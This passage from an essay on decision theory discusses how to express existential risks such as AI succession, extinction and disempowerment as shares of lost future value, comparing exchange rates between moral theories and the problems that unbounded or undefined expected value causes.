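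Leaving out the loss share doesn't avoid having to guess it. Readers who treat a 10% chance of doom as the loss of a tenth of the future have assumed a loss share of 100%, probably without noticing. Giving ranges is a better way to handle the uncertainty. If succession has a probability of 5–15% and a loss share of 50–95%, its expected loss is between 2.5% and about 14%, and readers can see how much of that range comes from the probability and how much from the loss share.

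In practice, surveys also have to be short, so Grace and colleagues gave many questions to random subsets of their participants. If a survey on lost future value does this, the same people still need to give both the probabilities and the loss shares. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether those who thought an outcome more likely also thought it worse.

Two questions per outcome would be enough. For succession, a survey could ask, "How likely is it that AI systems will run the world by 2100?" To find the loss share, it could then use a gamble like MacAskill and Moorhouse's and ask how large a risk of extinction participants would accept to replace succession with a future free of all three catastrophes. Participants who consider succession better than that future, or worse than extinction, would need a different gamble.

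A headline has room for only one number, and the expected loss is a poor choice. Most people would read "18.9%" as the chance that everyone dies, but that chance is 6.5% in the example. A headline that states the probability of a single event in plain words, such as "a 6.5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100", is much harder to misunderstand.

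## Can people who disagree about value share the scale?

People can use loss shares to translate a single forecaster's judgments, such as Ana's, into an expected loss. They can also use them to compare or combine the answers of people with different moral views. The first use only requires Ana to be consistent. Combining her answers with Ben's also requires deciding how much is at stake on her view compared with his, and neither of them can settle that by describing their own values more carefully.

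### What a consistent forecaster accepts

The gamble method relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone's ranking of prospects obeys four axioms, then one can assign a number to each outcome so that the higher-ranked prospect always has the higher expected value.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good |
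| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a gamble with some chance of A is better than the same gamble with B in A's place |

Without continuity, the gamble method may not give an answer. Suppose Ana would refuse any risk of extinction, however small, if she could have a guaranteed comfortable future instead. The method would have to value the comfortable future at 1, the same as a best feasible future, even though she thinks the latter is better.

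Independence lets forecasters value outcomes one at a time, and people often violate it. Suppose Ana prefers a guaranteed comfortable future to a 98% chance of a best feasible future and a 2% chance of extinction. Her preference implies that the comfortable future is worth more than 0.98 to her. Now suppose humanity has a 90% chance of extinction whatever she does, so she must choose between a 10% chance of the comfortable future and a 9.8% chance of the best feasible one. Many people would switch to the best feasible future, since 10% and 9.8% seem almost the same. But that choice implies that the comfortable future is worth less than 0.98. If Ana switches, no single loss share describes her view of the comfortable future.

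Some people refuse to rank futures because they think morality is only about how people act. MacAskill suspects that even they need something like a ranking to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. That seems right, but a person can easily make this comparison without assigning a precise value to either future.

### Outcomes that can't be compared

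Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend. Suppose Ana can't decide between a rich humanity without power and a poor one that governs itself. If she thought they were exactly equal, making the poor one slightly richer should make her prefer it. If she still can't decide, then in her view the two futures aren't equal and neither is better, which completeness rules out.

The gamble method then gives a range. Ana might be sure that the powerless future is better than a gamble with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise, and worse than the same gamble with a 60% chance, but be unable to rank it against the gambles in between. The powerless future's loss share is therefore 40–70%, and a 10% chance of that future gives an expected loss of 4–7%.

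Using a range can obscure comparisons that Ana is sure about. If the AI systems in charge also cured a painful disease, the value of the powerless future might rise from 0.30–0.60 to 0.31–0.61. The two ranges overlap almost completely, although Ana is certain that the cure is an improvement. She can keep this information by using several complete scales, one for each way of weighing wealth against freedom that she finds reasonable, and calling a future better only if it is better on all of them. The cure is an improvement on every scale, but whether swapping freedom for wealth is an improvement depends on the scale, so she can't use this method to judge a policy that involves such a swap.

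### Five exchange rates between moral theories

Even people with complete and consistent rankings need an exchange rate to combine those rankings. For example, suppose a human-centred theory and a welfare theory are equally credible. The human-centred theory assigns no value to AI succession, while the welfare theory assigns value to good lives regardless of who lives them and gives great weight to suffering.

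| Theory | Best future | AI succession | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Welfare | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −10 |

Compared with the best future, AI succession loses 100% of the value on the human-centred theory and 10% on the welfare theory. The two 1s in the table needn't stand for the same amount of value, because multiplying every number in one row by 10 would still describe the same theory, just as the same prices can be listed in yen or dollars.

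In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi list five ways to set the exchange rate. They report no consensus on which is correct, or on whether such comparisons are meaningful. The table applies each method to the example and averages the two theories. Extinction is assigned zero value, and all four outcomes count equally towards the variance.

| Method | What the theories must agree on | Loss from AI succession | Loss from the worst future |
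|---|---|---|---|
| Best-zero | The gap between the best outcome and one of zero value | 55% | 650% |
| Range | The gap between the best outcome and the worst | 86% | 338% |
| Variance | How widely value varies across outcomes | 88% | 319% |
| Worst-zero | The gap between the worst outcome and one of zero value | 92% | 282% |
| Standard value | The gap between two chosen outcomes | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

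The range method divides each theory's values by the gap between its best and worst futures, which is 2 on the human-centred theory and 11 on the welfare theory. The best future is then worth 0.5 on the human-centred theory and about 0.09 on the welfare theory, an average of 0.295. AI succession is worth 0 and about 0.08 respectively, an average of 0.041, so it loses 86% of the value of the best future.

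The welfare theory has little influence here because it assigns the worst future such a low value. If that value were −1, the range method would give succession a loss of 55%. At −100, the loss would be 98%. It is odd that the loss when happy machines replace people should depend on an opinion about the worst possible future.

For the standard value method, MacAskill and Assadi suggest comparing the actual world with one that is identical except that somebody stubbed a toe. Suppose the harm of the stubbed toe, as a share of the gap between extinction and the best future, is ten times as large on the welfare theory as on the human-centred one. Setting that harm equal on both theories makes the welfare theory's gap a tenth the size of the other's, and succession loses 92%. If the share is instead ten times as large on the human-centred theory, succession loses only 18%. Depending on which outcomes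 are compared, the loss can be anything between 10% and 100%.

The best-zero answer, 55%, is the average of 100% and 10%. Anyone who averages a panel's loss shares is therefore using a method much like best-zero, probably without noticing. Averaging counts extinction as equally bad on every panelist's view, so a panelist who puts the loss at 10<sup>24</sup> lives has no more influence than one who puts it at eight billion. That may be fair to the panelists, but the average doesn't measure how much is at stake.

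The exchange rate can also change which policy looks better. Suppose a government can eliminate either a 4% chance of AI succession or a 2% chance of extinction, and the chance of the best future rises by the same amount. Preventing extinction gains 2 points under every method. Preventing succession gains 2.2 points under best-zero, 3.4 under range, and 0.7 under the standard value that assigns succession an 18% loss.

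Variance and standard value can also let very unlikely theories take over. Suppose a forecaster has four theories about how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones:

| How many times better the best uses are | Probability of the theory | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 billion | 0.09% | 9 million |

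The least likely theory supplies nearly all of the average, and a still more extreme theory could outweigh it. MacAskill and Assadi doubt anyone could know enough to assign probabilities that fall as fast as the stakes rise. They conclude that these methods probably give too much weight to theories with an enormous upside. Best-zero avoids the problem by making every theory's best future count the same, however high the stakes are under that theory.

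Since no exchange rate has general support, a forecaster should publish the 100% and the 10% separately. Many decisions don't need an exchange rate. For example, turning a risk of extinction into a chance of the best future is good on both theories. When the theories imply different choices, people can bargain or vote, as they do about other questions of value.

### When the future is worth almost nothing on average

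Stating a loss as a fraction of expected value can mislead even someone with only one theory of value. Suppose a forecaster gives the future a 50.5% chance of being worth 100 and a 49.5% chance of being worth −100, with extinction at 0. Its expected value is 1. If an event shifts one percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one, expected value falls to −1, a loss of 200%. The event is twice as bad as extinction, but only because extinction would lose just 1 point. The event's loss is 2% of the 100 points between extinction and the good future.

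Small differences in values can lead a forecaster to judge a free future no better than extinction. MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. The free future in an earlier example had 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. It is worth 60 if suffering has a weight of 4, but 0 if the weight is 10, and calculating loss shares would then require dividing by zero. With any greater weight, extinction would be an improvement. Forecasters who reach these conclusions can still report losses as shares of the difference in value between extinction and a best feasible future, provided they think that future is better than extinction.

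Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that people may know so little about the distant future that its expected value is zero. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Yet prominent arguments for preventing extinction assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. If people are completely ignorant about such distant times, every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia to cancel it out. Extinction would then be bad mainly because of the people it killed. In Kruus's example of a pandemic that kills everyone, this reduces the loss by a factor of 25,000, from 10<sup>16</sup> years of life to 4 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

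Loss shares would then look much as they do on a person-affecting view, because only the near future would count.

The cancellation has to be almost exact, though. Kruus counts a future as astronomically valuable if its expected value is at least that of 10<sup>14</sup> good lives, and finds that with a large future population, good outcomes need to be only slightly more likely than bad ones to reach that threshold. Suppose either all future lives are good or all are bad to the same degree. The chance of a good future would then have to be 55% with 10<sup>15</sup> lives at stake, but only 50.000000005% with 10<sup>24</sup>.

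There is at least some reason to think the future is more likely to be good than bad. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, thinks that future civilizations are more likely to try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and that their chance of succeeding is better than even. Kruus doubts that experience of human lives can settle the matter, because animals and digital minds may be numerous and may suffer. That is a good reason to be unsure whether the future will be good, but not to think that good and bad futures are exactly equally likely.

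### Losses without a limit

Loss shares can legitimately exceed 100%, and capping them there can reverse a decision. Suppose a policy prevents extinction, and the future it saves has a 10% chance of being the worst future, worth −10 on the welfare theory, and a 90% chance of being the best, worth 1. The expected value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, slightly worse than extinction, which is worth 0. If the forecaster caps losses at 100%, the worst future counts as 0, the expected value rises to 0.9, and the policy looks much better than extinction.

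The scale faces a bigger problem if value has an upper limit but no lower one. MacAskill and Assadi defend this asymmetry with their solar system full of suffering, which they call "Common-sense Infernotopia". Suppose that this future is coming, and that someone could use a risky technology that would either end civilization painlessly before the suffering begins or make the infernotopia ten times as large. It seems plausible that they should use it only if the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%, which implies that the larger one is ten times as bad.

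On this view, the worst use of all reachable stars could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as a utopia is good (see the earlier discussion of Dichotomy). Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that future would be an expected loss of 10<sup>13</sup> times the utopia's value, so no other outcome in the forecast would matter. With best-zero, this theory would also dominate any average that included it. With range, it would have almost no influence on the loss share of AI succession, because its best future would be so close to zero compared with its worst.

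A forecaster could impose a lower limit as well. But if the limit were −10 and a future already stood at −9.9, doubling the number of victims could lower its value by at most 0.1, which seems far too little. MacAskill and Assadi also object that limits on total value make the importance of helping someone today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, because those lives affect how close the total is to the limit.

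### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson argues that the future may have no expected value at all, even if every possible future has a finite value. The Pasadena game, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how this can happen. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the result is worth 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*, as a gain if *n* is odd and a loss if *n* is even. The chance of needing exactly *n* tosses is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so multiplying values by probabilities gives

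1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. With two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, they sum to about 1.04. Other orders can produce any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson's model of the distant future has the same defect. Life spreads into clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart for a disaster to spread between them. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, and the average life may be good or bad. Wilkinson approximates the result with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value *v* falls roughly in proportion to 1/|*v*|<sup>1.5</sup>. Calculating the expected value means multiplying this density by *v*, which gives a magnitude proportional to 1/√|*v*|.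 This shrinks so slowly that good futures contribute infinity and bad futures contribute minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

If a forecaster gives this model any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, and so is every loss share. The forecaster then can't use expected value to show that two breakfast cereals are equally good choices, even when neither affects the distant future.

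Growth might have a physical limit, or a disaster might strike every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that people don't know either of these for certain, and that a small chance that the model is right is enough. The argument does need a total view with no limit on value. If value had both an upper and a lower limit, expected value would always exist, which is one reason to reconsider a lower limit despite its drawbacks.

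Wilkinson's repair, Invariant Value Theory, ranks the possible futures from worst to best, leaves out the worst 1% and the best 1%, and averages the rest. It then shrinks the excluded share toward zero to test whether the average approaches a single number. In the Aquila game the average approaches 0, because the good and bad futures mirror each other. To compare two options, the extended form of the theory subtracts one option's value from the other's at each percentile before trimming the ends. By this method, saving a life today, if it changes nothing else, is better than not saving it by exactly one life.

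The extended form violates independence, the axiom that lets forecasters value outcomes one at a time. In an earlier version of the paper, *The unexpected value of the future* (2022), Wilkinson suggested that any satisfactory theory must obey this axiom. The later version argues that a theory can obey independence only by giving up some other very plausible condition.

The repair also fails to show what share of the future's value each option loses, though it can rank the options. If the future leans even slightly towards good outcomes, reducing the risk of extinction by any amount is infinitely better than not reducing it. Certain extinction and a 1% risk of extinction would then both be infinite losses, and dividing one infinity by another is undefined. Dividing the losses before the ignored share of futures shrinks to zero does give an answer, but in Wilkinson's model, halving the chance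 of survival would then lose about 75% of the future's value, not 50%. When only half of all futures contain survivors, ignoring the best 1% of all futures means ignoring the best 2% of those with survivors, which in this model halves the average value of the remaining futures with survivors.

Wilkinson also considers giving extreme outcomes less weight than is proportional to their size. This makes the averages finite, but people would be choosing an attitude to risk because it solved a mathematical problem, not because they found it reasonable. More modestly, forecasters could count value only up to a stated date or population and publish that limit with their loss shares.

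### A list instead of a scale

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid these problems because their endpoints don't need a common scale. Each endpoint needs its own evidence. A society that hasn't recovered by a certain date may still recover later, and a low estimated chance of survival is not the same as extinction.

The endpoints can overlap, so even their probabilities are hard to combine. Suppose the chances of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment are 10%, 15% and 20%. The chance of at least one is 20% if the first two happen only alongside disempowerment, and 45% if no two happen together. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives about a 61% chance of avoiding all three, and so a 39% chance of at least one, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this method because the endpoints may not be independent.

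A list of endpoints is useful for reporting what might happen, but it isn't enough to decide a trade-off. Suppose a safety policy would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and raise the chance of comfortable disempowerment by 3 percentage points. Anyone who accepts the policy has judged, at least implicitly, that disempowerment is at most a third as bad as extinction.

The list also contains value judgments. It defines collapse as losing "sufficient" civilizational capacity and disempowerment as losing "meaningful" agency. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that classifying disempowerment as existential involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. They also count human extinction as existential because they assume that no successors would preserve humanity's prospects, which is what people dispute about AI succession.

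Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that defining existential catastrophe without value terms might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage explicit talk of value, and people with different values might find it easier to agree on which events fit the definition. Greaves isn't convinced, because people could then disagree about how bad those events would be. Suppose a supporter of the human-centred theory and a supporter of the welfare theory both give AI succession a 10% chance and expect no other disaster. If the definition lists AI succession, both report a 10% chance of existential catastrophe but disagree about how bad it would be. If the definition requires a loss of more than half of future value, they agree that an existential catastrophe would be terrible, but the supporter of the human-centred theory reports a 10% chance and the supporter of the welfare theory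 reports 0%.

Greaves finds neither arrangement clearly better for discussion. For scientific work, she would keep value in the definition and use it to choose which events, such as a lock-in that relies on AI, to study separately in more neutral terms.
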